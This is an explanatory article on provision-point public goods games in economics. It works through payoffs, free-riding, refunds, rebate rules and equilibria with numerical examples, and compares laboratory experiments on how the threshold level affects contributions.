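# Provision-point public goods games: how a funding threshold changes contributions and free-riding

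## What a provision point is and how it changes payoffs

In a provision-point public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to give towards something that would benefit all of them, and they get it only if the contributions reach a stated total, called the provision point or threshold. Economists study the game in laboratories, but fundraisers use the same arrangement. In 1979 the Association of Oregon Faculties wanted $30,000 to hire a lobbyist at the state legislature. It asked faculty for the money and promised to return every contribution if the total fell short, as the economists Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee recount in *Voluntary Contribution Games* (1991).

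People are often tempted to let others pay for lobbying. The Association of Oregon Faculties' *History of AOF* lists what the group has won since its founding in 1978, including cheaper tuition for family members, use of campus health centers and earmarked salary increases. It would be hard to keep such gains from a professor who had given nothing. Economists call a good public if it is non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from enjoying it, and non-rivalrous, meaning one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). If Bob pays for a streetlight, his neighbor Sally gets the light too.

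Free-riding means contributing nothing while hoping to benefit from what others contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* entry distinguishes two failures that the incentive to free-ride can cause. In the first, everyone holds back and the group gets no good, so there is no benefit to free-ride on. In the second, enough people pay for the good and the rest enjoy it for free. A group that reaches its threshold avoids the first failure but may still have many free-riders.

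### The game without a threshold

The usual starting point is a simpler game, the linear public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment of E tokens and divides it between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account is worth one token to its owner. A token in the group account pays a fixed amount, m, to every player, including the one who put it there. A player who contributes c, in a group whose contributions total C, ends up with:

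Payoff = E − c + m × C

The number m is the marginal per capita return, which Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) define in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* as the ratio of benefit to cost when a player moves one token from the private account to the group account. If m is below 1, a player who contributes a token gets back less than it was worth. If N × m is above 1, the group as a whole gets back more than the token was worth. When both conditions hold, each player does best by giving nothing, but the group does best if everyone gives everything.

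Take ten players with ten tokens each and a return of 0.3, a group size and return that Isaac and colleagues used. A contributed token yields 0.3 to each of ten people, so the group turns one token into three. Its giver has swapped one token for 0.3. Here is what one player earns by giving nothing or everything, for three levels of generosity among the other nine:

| Total given by the other nine | Player gives 0 | Player gives 10 |
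|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 45 | 23.5 | 16.5 |
| 90 | 37 | 30 |

In every row, the player earns 7 tokens less by giving everything than by giving nothing. Giving nothing is therefore the player's best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. If all ten players give nothing, they earn 10 tokens each instead of the 30 they would have earned if everyone had given everything.

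### Adding the threshold

With a provision point, the return on a token is no longer constant. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, describe the standard version. If total contributions reach the threshold T, every player receives the same reward R, whether or not that player gave anything. If the total falls short, nobody receives the reward, and the contributors lose what they gave unless the rules promise a refund. The payoffs are:

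| Outcome | No refund | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Total below T | E − c | E |
| Total at or above T | E + R − c | E + R − c |

In a provision-point game, the token that completes the threshold produces the whole good at once. Earlier tokens produce nothing on their own, and in the standard version any later token is wasted. A marginal return is not very useful for describing such a good, so Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, developed a parallel measure for threshold games called the step return, which is the group's total reward divided by the provision point.

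Cadsby and Maynes also require T to be larger than one player's endowment and smaller than the whole group's, so no one can buy the good alone and the group can afford it without giving up everything. The first limit matters, as a two-person example from the encyclopedia's entry on public goods helps show. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If one of them buys it alone, the buyer loses 50 and the other gains 100. If they split the cost, each gains 25. As in the linear game, Bob does better by not paying whatever Sally does, since he gets 100 instead of 25 if she pays and 0 instead of −50 if she doesn't.

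Now suppose that neither of them has more than 100 to spend, and that Sally puts in 75. If Bob gives nothing, the station isn't built and he earns 0, whereas paying his half would earn him 25. His best choice now depends on what he expects Sally to give. He is still tempted to leave the paying to others, since he would be better off if Sally could cover his share, but giving nothing is no longer always his best choice.

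### The threshold as a share of what the group has

A threshold of 50 tokens is modest for a group that holds 200 and severe for one that holds 55. To compare games of different sizes, divide the provision point by the group's total endowment. The result is the threshold share:

s = T / (N × E)

The threshold share s also determines how much each player contributes if all contribute equally. Each contributes T/N, which equals s × E because T = s × N × E. With a threshold share of 0.5, each player contributes half of their endowment, however many players there are.

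In the virtual-reality experiment in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), two participants have 56 items of trash each and must together recycle at least 84 of the 112 items, a threshold share of 0.75. An equal share is 42 items each, but if one participant recycles all 56, the other needs to recycle only 28 for the pair to reach the threshold. Contributing something but less than an equal share is called cheap riding, and a threshold allows it whenever someone else is willing to give more.

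Cadsby and Maynes ran their games with ten players, ten tokens each and three different thresholds. Some of their sessions can be set side by side:

| Threshold, T | Threshold share, s | Equal share, T/N | Reward, R | Net reward, R − T/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

The reward rises with the threshold so that someone who contributes an equal share gains a net 2.5 tokens at either threshold. If the reward had stayed at 7.5 when the threshold rose from 50 to 75, that person would have contributed 7.5 tokens to receive 7.5. It would then have been impossible to tell whether a drop in contributions came from the higher threshold or from the loss of profit.

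Outside the laboratory, the threshold's share of the group's total endowment is usually unknown. The Oregon appeal had a threshold of $30,000, but its endowment was whatever the state's faculty could afford to give, which an organizer can only guess.

### One game at 49, 50 and 60 tokens

The middle row of that table can serve as an example, with ten players who have ten tokens each, a threshold of 50 and a reward of 7.5. We can compare a free-rider, who gives 0, with an equal sharer, who gives 5. The other eight players contribute the rest of the total, and tokens above 50 are wasted.

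| Total contributed | Free-rider earns | Equal sharer earns | All ten players earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, no refund | 10 | 5 | 51 |
| 49, with refund | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 60 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 115 |

If there is no refund, raising total contributions from 49 to 50 tokens increases the group's earnings from 51 to 125. A free-rider who could see that the total was 49 would give up one token and receive 7.5 in return. But players choose privately and at the same time, so nobody can see the total before deciding.

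When total contributions rise from 50 to 60 tokens, neither of the two players in the table earns more. The other eight players contribute the extra 10 tokens, which leaves the group 10 tokens poorer than it needed to be.

The free-rider earns 5 tokens more than the equal sharer in every row except the one with a refund. Whether the equal sharer would earn more by giving nothing depends on whether their 5 tokens decide if the group reaches the threshold. At a total of exactly 50, withdrawing them lowers the total to 45, the group loses the good, and the player earns 10 instead of 12.5. At 60, withdrawing them leaves 55, the group still gets the good, and the player earns 17.5. A player is called pivotal when their contribution decides if the threshold is reached, so the equal sharer is pivotal at 50 but not at 60.

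### Rules that differ between experiments

Two games with the same players, threshold and reward can still give people quite different reasons to contribute. Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker in 1989, and Ramzi Suleiman and Amnon Rapoport in 1992, both studied what happens when the threshold goes up, and their results appeared to conflict. Cadsby and Maynes attribute the apparent conflict to other features of the games that varied along with the threshold.

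One such feature is how finely players can divide their money. A continuous rule lets them give any amount up to the endowment, while a binary rule lets them give only all of it or none. Suleiman and Rapoport's players had an intermediate rule, with a choice of six whole-number amounts. The binary rule can make contributing unprofitable even when the group reaches the threshold. In the worked example, five of the ten players would have to give all ten of their tokens, and each would finish with only the reward of 7.5. Under the continuous rule, the same reward more than repays a player who gives an equal share of 5 tokens. The binary rule also prevents the ten players from reaching exactly 50 by all making the same choice, since their total would be either 0 or 100.

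A refund, or money-back guarantee, returns contributors' money if the group falls short of the threshold. In the worked example, it raises the equal sharer's payoff from 5 to 10 when contributions total 49. At 50 and above it changes nothing, and the free-rider keeps the 5-token advantage. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tested the guarantee alongside a "fair share" rule that enforces contributions once the group effort succeeds. That rule targets the free-rider's advantage directly, but it needs somebody with the power to collect, which the organizer of a voluntary appeal normally lacks.

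The game also needs a rule for contributions above the threshold. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) compared three. The organizer can discard the excess, return it to contributors in proportion to what they gave, or spend it for the group's benefit. Marks and Croson call the third rule a utilization rebate, even though nobody gets money back. The three rules give these payoffs in the worked example when contributions total 60 tokens. The last row assumes that each extra token adds 0.15 to every player's reward, the average rate over the first 50 tokens.

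| Use of the 10 excess tokens | Free-rider earns | Equal sharer earns | All ten players earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 17.5 | 12.5 | 115 |
| Returned in proportion | 17.5 | 13.3 | 125 |
| Spent on more of the good | 19 | 14 | 130 |

Returning the excess reduces what an overshoot costs contributors but does not benefit free-riders. Spending it on a better good benefits everyone, including free-riders, and makes the game above the threshold close to the linear game. The terminology does not reliably show which rule applies. Cadsby and Maynes reserve "provision point" for games in which extra contributions buy extra benefit, and say "threshold" when the excess is lost. Marks and Croson use "threshold public good" under all three rules. An organizer can combine any of these rules with a refund. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a game in which players get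 their full contributions back if the total falls short of the threshold, and any surplus goes into improving the good.

Finally, a group may play once or many times. Isaac and colleagues ran their linear game for ten rounds, with a new endowment each round and no tokens carried over. Cadsby and Maynes began with 14 rounds and moved to 25, because many groups had not settled into a stable pattern after 14. Repetition lets people learn the rules and see how far the last total was from the threshold. Players may also give now in the hope that others will give later, a reason to contribute that a single round lacks. Faculty who received the Oregon appeal had no earlier round to learn from.

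## Why a threshold makes some contributions worthwhile

In the linear game, a player does best by giving nothing whatever the others do. With a provision point, the best choice depends on how close the others bring the group to the threshold. Take the worked game again, with ten players, ten tokens each, a threshold of 50, a reward of 7.5 and no refund. Suppose one player somehow knew what the other nine were going to give:

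| Total given by the other nine | Tokens still needed | Player's best contribution | Earnings from giving it | Earnings from giving 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 43 | 7 | 7 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 1 | 1 | 16.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

If the others give 40, the player would have to give 10 tokens to reach the threshold, which is more than the reward of 7.5. If they give 43, the player should give 7, even though that is more than an equal share, because the reward is slightly larger. If they give 50, the threshold is already met. A contribution is therefore worth making when the others leave a gap smaller than the reward, and the best contribution is the size of the gap.

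### Which totals are stable

Players can't see what the others are giving, so game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. The definition doesn't cover how a group would reach one.

In one equilibrium, nobody gives anything. A player who gave alone could give at most 10 tokens, leaving the group 40 short, and would lose whatever they gave. The linear game also has this zero-contribution equilibrium.

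The threshold adds many more. Suppose contributions total exactly 50 and nobody gives more than 7.5. A player who gives less loses a reward worth at least as much as their payment, and a player who gives more wastes the extra. Nobody gains by changing, so this is a threshold equilibrium. If one player were giving 8 tokens, the outcome would not be stable, since that player would rather keep the 8 than receive 7.5. For N players, the conditions for a threshold equilibrium are:

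c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N = T, with no player's contribution above R

When players can give any amount, infinitely many divisions meet these conditions. Cadsby and Maynes point out that only one of them has everyone giving the same amount, T/N, and that this equal division meets the conditions only if the reward is at least T/N.

Totals above 50 are unstable because the excess brings no benefit. At 50.5, any contributor could keep half a token and the group would still get the good. This argument requires that players can trim their contributions. Suppose instead that they had to give all ten tokens or none, with a threshold of 25 and a reward of 12. Three contributors would give 30 tokens, 5 more than needed. That total would be stable, because any contributor who withdrew would save 10 tokens but lose the reward of 12.

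Without a refund, totals between 0 and 50 are also unstable, because everyone who contributed loses their contribution and would have done better to give nothing or, if the shortfall was small enough, to cover it.

A threshold equilibrium can still include free-riders. In the worked game nobody will give more than 7.5 tokens, so it takes at least seven people to raise 50, and the other three can give nothing. For example, six players might give 7.5 each and a seventh 5. The six finish with 10 tokens each, the same as they would have had without the good, while the three free-riders finish with 17.5 each. The group earns 125 tokens in total, the same as when everyone gives 5.

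A refund leaves all the threshold equilibria in place but makes some failures stable as well, because people who get their money back gain nothing by withdrawing it. Suppose each of the ten players gives 4.7 tokens, for a total of 47. To close the gap alone, a player would have to add 3 tokens and pay 7.7 in all, which is more than the reward. So the group stays 3 tokens short of funding a good that costs 50 tokens and would bring its members 75.

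The smallest gap at which a group can get stuck like this follows from adding up the players' incentives. For nobody to want to close the gap, each player's contribution plus the gap must be at least R. Adding this up over all N players, and remembering that their contributions total T minus the gap, gives:

Gap ≥ (N × R − T) / (N − 1)

In the worked game, that is 25/9, or about 2.8 tokens. If the group is short of the threshold by less than this, at least one player would gain by contributing the rest.

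### A playground that three people value differently

Bagnoli and McKee illustrate the equilibria with a playground that costs 25 and is worth 5, 10 and 20 to three people, whom we can call Ann, Ben and Cara. It is worth 35 to them together, so they should build it, but none of them would pay for it alone. They can't split the cost equally either, because an equal share is 8.33 and Ann would get only 5 for it. They have many other ways to divide the 25:

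| How they divide the cost | Ann (value 5) | Ben (value 10) | Cara (value 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same fraction of their value | 3.57 | 7.14 | 14.29 |
| Everyone gains the same amount | 1.67 | 6.67 | 16.67 |
| Cara pays the most she would accept | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Cara pays the least the others would allow | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Every row is a threshold equilibrium. Either Ann or Ben could free-ride entirely, but not both at once, because Cara will not contribute more than 20. Cara always has to contribute at least 10, because Ann and Ben will contribute at most 15 between them.

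With a refund, the three can also fail to fund the playground. Suppose Ann offers 0, Ben offers 5 and Cara offers 15, leaving them 5 short. If Ann adds the missing 5, she pays 5 for something worth 5 to her. If Ben adds it instead, he pays 10 in total for something worth 10 to him, and if Cara does, she pays 20 for something worth 20 to her. None of them gains by closing the gap, so the playground isn't built, even though it is worth 10 more than it costs.

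### One contributor or all of them

The players' problem depends on how many of them must contribute. Suppose two people have 4 tokens each and can give all or none. If the group reaches its threshold, each receives 6 tokens. If it falls short, contributions are not refunded. Here is what one of them earns when the threshold is 4 tokens, so one contributor is enough, and when it is 8, so both must give.

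| Player's choice | One needed, other keeps | One needed, other gives | Both needed, other keeps | Both needed, other gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Give | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

When either of two players can meet the threshold alone, they are in a game of Chicken. Each would rather give than have nobody give, but would much rather the other gave. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one for each possible contributor, and the players disagree about which is better. Zero contributions is not an equilibrium, since either player would then gain by meeting the threshold. Cadsby and Maynes's condition that T exceed one player's endowment excludes games like this.

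When the good requires both players' tokens, nobody can free-ride, and the game becomes one of assurance. A player who expects the other to give does best by giving too, but one who gives alone ends up with nothing. Giving earns more on average only if the other player gives with a probability above two thirds. A player who thought the chances were even would expect 3 tokens from giving and 4 from keeping. With a refund, a lone contributor would finish with 4 tokens, so giving would never earn less than keeping.

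The name Chicken therefore fits only some thresholds. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, call the game that needs one contributor the Volunteer's Dilemma and the game that needs everyone the Stag Hunt. Thresholds in between have features of both. If a group of five needs three contributors, a player's contribution may be wasted because too few others contribute, as in the assurance game, or unnecessary because enough others do, as in Chicken.

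Bolle and Spiller ran these games with groups of four, a contribution cost of 0.4 times the reward and no refund. When all four had to contribute, contribution rates ranged from 74% to 93%. A player who assumed that each of the others had only a 50% chance of contributing should have kept their money, so these players trusted one another considerably more than that.

### All-or-nothing contributions

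In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) worked out the equilibria when each player must give a fixed amount or nothing. Suppose five players have 3 tokens each, the threshold is 9 and the reward is 10. The group needs three contributors, and the cost of contributing is 0.3 times the reward.

Without a refund, and if nobody randomizes, the group is in equilibrium when exactly three people give or when nobody does. There are ten ways to choose the three. Each contributor finishes with 10 tokens and each free-rider with 13, so everyone would prefer to be one of the two free-riders. With a refund, the group is also in equilibrium when only one person gives, because no other player can bring the number of contributors up to three alone. The group is not in equilibrium when two people give, because any of the other three players could give 3 tokens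 and receive 10.

Five strangers who can't talk have no obvious way to choose the three contributors. They can all follow the same rule and still have a chance of success if each gives with some probability p, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. This is an equilibrium only if giving and keeping earn a player the same on average, because otherwise the player would choose whichever earned more.

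Without a refund, a contributor always gives up E. The contribution brings in R only when it is pivotal, which happens when exactly k − 1 of the other players give, where k is the number needed. The condition is:

Probability that exactly k − 1 others give × R = E

With five players and three needed, a player is pivotal when exactly two of the other four give. There are six ways to choose those two, so:

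6 × p² × (1 − p)² = 0.3

Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives p × (1 − p) ≈ 0.224, which has solutions p ≈ 0.34 and p ≈ 0.66. The chance that at least three of the five players give is about 0.22 in the lower equilibrium and 0.78 in the higher one.

There are two solutions because the chance of being pivotal rises and then falls as p increases. It is 0.15 when p is 0.2, mostly because too few others give, and 0.15 again when p is 0.8, mostly because too many do. It peaks at 0.375 when p is 0.5. If contributing cost more than 0.375 times the reward, no value of p would make it worthwhile and there would be no equilibrium of this kind.

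The lower equilibrium is also a tipping point. If everyone's probability of giving rises from 0.34 to 0.40, the chance of being pivotal rises to 0.35, giving becomes more profitable than keeping, and players have a reason to give even more often. If it falls to 0.25, the chance of being pivotal drops to 0.21 and players have a reason to stop giving. Around the higher equilibrium, the incentives instead push players back towards 0.66.

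A refund changes the calculation because contributing costs nothing when the group falls short. A player who gives gains R − E when pivotal and loses E when enough others would have given anyway. In equilibrium the two balance:

Probability that exactly k − 1 others give × (R − E) = Probability that at least k others give × E

For the example, this becomes:

6p²(1 − p)² × 7 = [4p³(1 − p) + p⁴] × 3

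The only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.69. Here are the three mixed equilibria together:

| Equilibrium | Chance that each player gives | Average number of contributors | Chance of reaching the threshold | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, lower | 0.34 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 4.1 |
| No refund, higher | 0.66 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 8.9 |
| Refund | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 9.4 |

The higher number of contributors is an example of a general result from Palfrey and Rosenthal, who found that every mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more people contribute on average. But even in the best of the three, players waste money. If exactly three players gave, average earnings would be 11.2.

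Palfrey and Rosenthal also found that mixed equilibria "disappear" as groups grow large. Doubling the example's group to ten players and the number needed to six helps show why. The threshold share stays at 0.6, but the chance of being pivotal never exceeds 0.26, whatever probability of giving the players choose, so a cost of 0.3 times the reward is too high. With 100 players and 60 needed, the chance never exceeds about 0.08. An outcome in which exactly 60 people give is still an equilibrium, because each of them is pivotal, but the players would need a way to know which 60 should give.

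People's choices seem to fall between random play and full coordination. Bolle and Spiller fitted one model to all their four-player games, including versions in which contributing helped to produce something harmful. They estimated that players followed the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff 49% of the time. In most games with a threshold of two or three contributors, this is the higher mixed equilibrium. They estimated that players followed the equilibrium that would have earned the group the most 0% of the time. When the good was beneficial, being pivotal in one round also made players more likely to contribute in the next, even though they were then playing with different people. When it was harmful, being pivotal made them less likely to contribute.

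When endowments differ, it can be hard to work out which sets of contributors are stable. Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, study a game in which people give everything or nothing and the reward grows with the total. In one of their examples, the threshold is 12, ten people have 2 units each and five people have 5. In equilibrium, either six of the poorer people or three of the richer ones can fund the project, but a mixed group cannot. Its total would be either too small to repay a rich contributor or so large that a poor one could safely withdraw. They prove that deciding whether any successful equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and strangers deciding separately are unlikely to do better.

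### The argument that a refund is enough

In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) studied players who can give any amount. Their example is a streetlight, with a refund if the offers don't cover its cost. Everybody knows the cost and what the light is worth to everybody else. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that if the light is worth more to the group than it costs, every equilibrium that survives two further tests raises exactly the cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. Selfish people would therefore fund it without a government making them.

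When the offers add up to exactly the cost of a streetlight, each contributor is pivotal, because taking back even a small amount means there is no light. Nobody can save a little money by accepting a slightly dimmer one. This argument depends on the good coming in one indivisible piece. Bagnoli and Lipman give an example with two people who each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so the pair should buy both. If each gives 1.15 and one then cuts their contribution to 0.15, the total still covers the first light. That person loses 0.7 in value but saves 1, so buying both lights is not an equilibrium.

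Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to collect for one streetlight at a time, but the proof then needs stronger assumptions about how people reason. *Voluntary provision of public goods* (Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee, 1992) reports experiments with several units, run because it was unclear whether people would play as those assumptions require. The difficulty matters for fundraisers because many of them can put almost any sum to use, so a donor who gives a little less loses only a little of the good.

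The next premise is that contributions are refunded if the group misses the threshold. Without a refund, a person who gives while nobody else does loses money, so the zero-contribution equilibrium is strict, meaning that anyone who departs from it alone ends up worse off. With a refund, that person gets the money back and loses nothing. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015) restates the matching result for all-or-nothing games, which is that with a refund, the only strict equilibria are those with exactly as many contributors as the group needs.

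But the playground group that got stuck at 0, 5 and 15 also had a refund. To rule out such outcomes, Bagnoli and Lipman need to exclude some kinds of play. They start with dominated offers, which are never better than another available offer and sometimes worse. Offering more than the good is worth to you is dominated because you may pay too much if the group succeeds, and if it fails, you get your money back and would have done just as well with a lower offer.

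Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. Neither will offer 0.6 or more, so each knows that an offer of 0.4 or less can't bring the total to 1. An offer slightly above 0.4 costs nothing if the total falls short and earns a profit if the streetlight is funded. This rules out every equilibrium in which the streetlight isn't funded, because in all of them both people offer 0.4 or less.

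With three or more people, we also need to check that each player's choice in an equilibrium would still be best if there were a tiny chance of the others making mistakes. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara offer 0, 5 and 15, which leaves them 5 short. Neither Ann nor Ben will offer as much as the playground is worth to them, even by mistake, so neither will raise their offer by the full 5. If Cara stays at 15, the playground gets built only if both of them raise their offers by mistake at once. If she offers 16, the gap is 4 and a mistake by one of them can be enough. When mistakes are rare and independent, one is far more likely than two together, so Cara should raise her offer and the equilibrium at 0, 5 and 15 fails the check.

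Bagnoli and Lipman have to apply their exclusion to mistakes as well as to planned offers. In the streetlight example, where the light is worth 0.6 to each of two people, suppose each person's most likely mistake were to offer the full cost of 1. Each would then do best to offer nothing, because the other's mistake would pay for everything and any offer of their own would be wasted, so zero contributions would pass the test. Bagnoli and Lipman consider such mistakes implausible, since nobody should offer 1 for something worth 0.6 to them. That seems right for someone who understands the rules, but a newcomer might well make that mistake.

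The test also assumes very little noise in people's offers. Cara's reasoning works only if the chance of two slips is negligible compared with the chance of one. If Ann's and Ben's offers varied a lot, she would have to weigh the better chance of success against paying more whenever the group would have succeeded anyway. Depending on the odds, she might be right to stay at 15 or even to offer less. So the proof gives a good reason to think that failures with a refund are fragile, but it doesn't establish that real groups will escape them. Bagnoli and McKee tested whether they do in the laboratory.

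### Agreeing on who pays

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem selects every threshold equilibrium of the playground game, including one in which Cara pays 20 and one in which she pays 10. The players still have to settle on the same division without talking. Suppose Ann and Ben think everyone should gain the same amount, so they offer 1.67 and 6.67, while Cara thinks everyone should pay the same fraction of their value and offers 14.29. All three are trying to be fair and to reach an efficient equilibrium, but their offers total 22.63 and the playground isn't built.

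An equal split is an obvious choice for identical players, and Cadsby and Maynes suggest that this may help them coordinate when they can give any amount. An equal split isn't available in the all-or-nothing game, so there is reason to expect fewer groups to reach the threshold.

Dufwenberg and Patel asked whether people's wish to repay kindness could settle who pays in all-or-nothing games. On its own it doesn't, since a free-rider whose contribution isn't needed can't help a contributor by joining in. It can if extra contributors reduce each other's costs. In one example, a group of three needs two contributors, and two of the three are friends who care strongly about repaying each other. If one friend contributes alongside the third person, the other friend will join in to reduce the first friend's share. In the only strict equilibrium, both friends contribute and the third person free-rides.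 But the players need to know how each of them feels about the others, and with different relationships the game may have several equilibria or no strict one.

Finally, the argument assumes complete information. Cara must know what the playground is worth to Ann to work out that Ann will never offer 5. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption and say that people who lack the information may give too little, because each weighs paying less against a lower chance of success. They argue that a little uncertainty should do little harm in the case of a single streetlight, because the efficient equilibria are robust to small changes in the game.

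Uncertainty about the cost can do more harm. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* analyzes a game in which people contribute before they know how much the good will cost. In many cases, every equilibrium provides too little of the good. For some cost distributions, this happens even when the uncertainty is arbitrarily small, and it always happens when the uncertainty is large enough. If nobody knows the exact threshold, contributors can't be certain that their contributions are pivotal, because the group can't aim to raise exactly the required amount. The Oregon faculty knew their target was $30,000, but not how much a lobbyist was worth to each of their colleagues.

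## How high the threshold is set: the share of what the group could contribute

A group that has to raise 75 of its 100 tokens can tolerate fewer free-riders than one that has to raise 25, but each contributor loses more if the group falls short. These effects oppose each other, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a higher threshold makes success more or less likely.

### Room for free-riders

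Suppose ten players have ten tokens each and the reward is at least 10. Any of them would then be willing to give everything if the good depended on it. The group needs only enough contributors to cover the threshold at ten tokens each, and everyone else can give nothing:

| Threshold, T | Threshold share, s | Equal share, T/N | Fewest contributors | Most free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 2.5 | 3 | 7 |
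| 50 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 75% | 7.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At a threshold of 75, for example, seven players can raise only 70 tokens, so an eighth has to give at least 5.

A smaller reward leaves less room for free-riding, because in equilibrium nobody contributes more than the reward. The minimum number of contributors is the threshold T divided by the reward R or the endowment E, whichever is smaller, rounded up. In the games where Cadsby and Maynes kept the net reward at 2.5, at most five players can free-ride at a threshold of 25, three at 50 and two at 75.

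Cheap riding remains possible at higher thresholds than free-riding does. At a threshold of 95 tokens, the group fails if anyone gives nothing, but it can still succeed if one player gives 5 and the other nine give 10 each. Cheap riding becomes impossible only when the threshold requires every token the group has.

### What contributors stand to lose

Without a refund, a player who gives an equal share loses 2.5 tokens if the group misses a threshold of 25, and 7.5 if it misses a threshold of 75. Suppose this player thinks the other nine will either all give their equal shares or fall far short. Giving an equal share is then worthwhile only if the chance that the others do their part is above:

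T / (N × R)

In the same three games, the required chance is 50%, 67% and 75%. A player needs more confidence at the higher thresholds because the same gain comes with a larger possible loss. The required chance is also the inverse of the step return, so a lower step return could equally explain any extra failures at the higher thresholds.

The all-or-nothing game with five players, 3 tokens each, a reward of 10 and no refund shows the same problem more fully. The group needed three contributors when we worked out its equilibria. Here are the results when it needs anywhere from two to five:

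| Contributors needed | Threshold share | Giving starts to pay when each other player gives with probability | Probability of giving in the higher equilibrium | Chance of success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the threshold would make success more likely if players always settled on the higher equilibrium, but it also raises the tipping point. In a group of five, a player who expects each of the others to give with a probability of 0.7 should still keep their tokens if all five must contribute, whereas a probability of 0.11 is enough to make giving worthwhile if only two must. A high threshold therefore suits people who already trust one another, while strangers may never get past the tipping point.

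If the group needs every token and the reward is larger than the endowment, a player who gets a refund when the group falls short can't lose by giving everything, as in the two-person assurance game. So we might expect high thresholds to work much better with refunds than without them.

### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

In *The assurance problem in a laboratory market* (1989), Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker gave groups of four a provision point of 108, 216 or 248 tokens. If each player had 62 tokens, just enough for the group to reach the highest provision point, the thresholds were 44%, 87% and 100% of what the group could contribute.

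Once a group reached its provision point, each player received 0.3 tokens for every token the group contributed. If four players split a provision point of 108 tokens equally, each gave 27 and received 32.4; at 248 tokens, each gave 62 and received 74.4. Each token above the provision point also returned 0.3 to every player, so it benefited the group, but its contributor lost 0.7.

Without refunds, a higher provision point attracted larger contributions at first, but groups also missed it more often. The difference in contributions faded, and in the later rounds the height of the provision point no longer seemed to matter. Refunds greatly improved provision when the provision point was 216 tokens, and especially when it was 248.

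Players had less reason to hit the threshold exactly because extra tokens still produced a benefit. Marks and Croson report that only 3% of outcomes with the 216-token threshold were Nash equilibria, against 54% in Bagnoli and McKee's experiment, where excess contributions were lost. They think the gap is mainly due to how the excess was treated, although the two experiments also differed in group size, net earnings, the wording of the instructions and what players knew.

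Suleiman and Rapoport (1992), in *Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution*, studied twelve groups of five. Each player had 5 tokens and could give any whole number of them. The threshold was 10, 15 or 20 tokens. The reward was always 10, and tokens above the threshold added nothing to it. Players made several decisions without learning the results in between.

| Threshold, T | Threshold share, s | Average contribution, as a share of endowment | Provision rate |
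|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 53% | 85% |
| 15 | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 39% |

People gave more when the threshold was higher, but average contributions rose by only 20 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, while the threshold share rose by 40. Groups gave more than they needed at the two lower thresholds and less at the highest.

Suleiman and Rapoport suggest that, with their rewards and endowments, groups would do best at a threshold share of 50%, giving more than they needed below it and less than they needed above it. Cadsby and Maynes point out that this doesn't fit the middle row, where the threshold share was 60% and groups still gave 10% more than they needed. They also argue that the best threshold depends on the reward.

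In a follow-up experiment, *Incremental contribution in step-level public goods games with asymmetric players* (1993), Rapoport and Suleiman gave the five players 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 tokens, again 25 in total. Provision rates were 80%, 65% and 12% at the same three thresholds, so unequal endowments reduced provision most at the highest one. Splitting that threshold of 20 tokens equally would require 4 from each player, but the poorest had only 3. The paper reports that richer and poorer members gave about the same proportion of what they had. That is one fair way to share the contribution, but at a threshold share of 80%, everyone would have to give 80% of their tokens, and on average they gave 60%.

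Without refunds, provision fell steeply as the threshold rose in one experiment, but in the other the threshold hardly mattered by the later rounds.

### Changing the threshold and the reward separately

A difference in net rewards might explain the conflict. Suleiman and Rapoport kept the reward at 10 while the equal share rose from 2 tokens to 3 and then 4, so the net reward fell from 8 to 7 and then 6. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker raised the reward with the threshold, and the net reward rose from 5.4 to 10.8 and then 12.4. Neither experiment separated the effect of a higher threshold from that of a different net reward.

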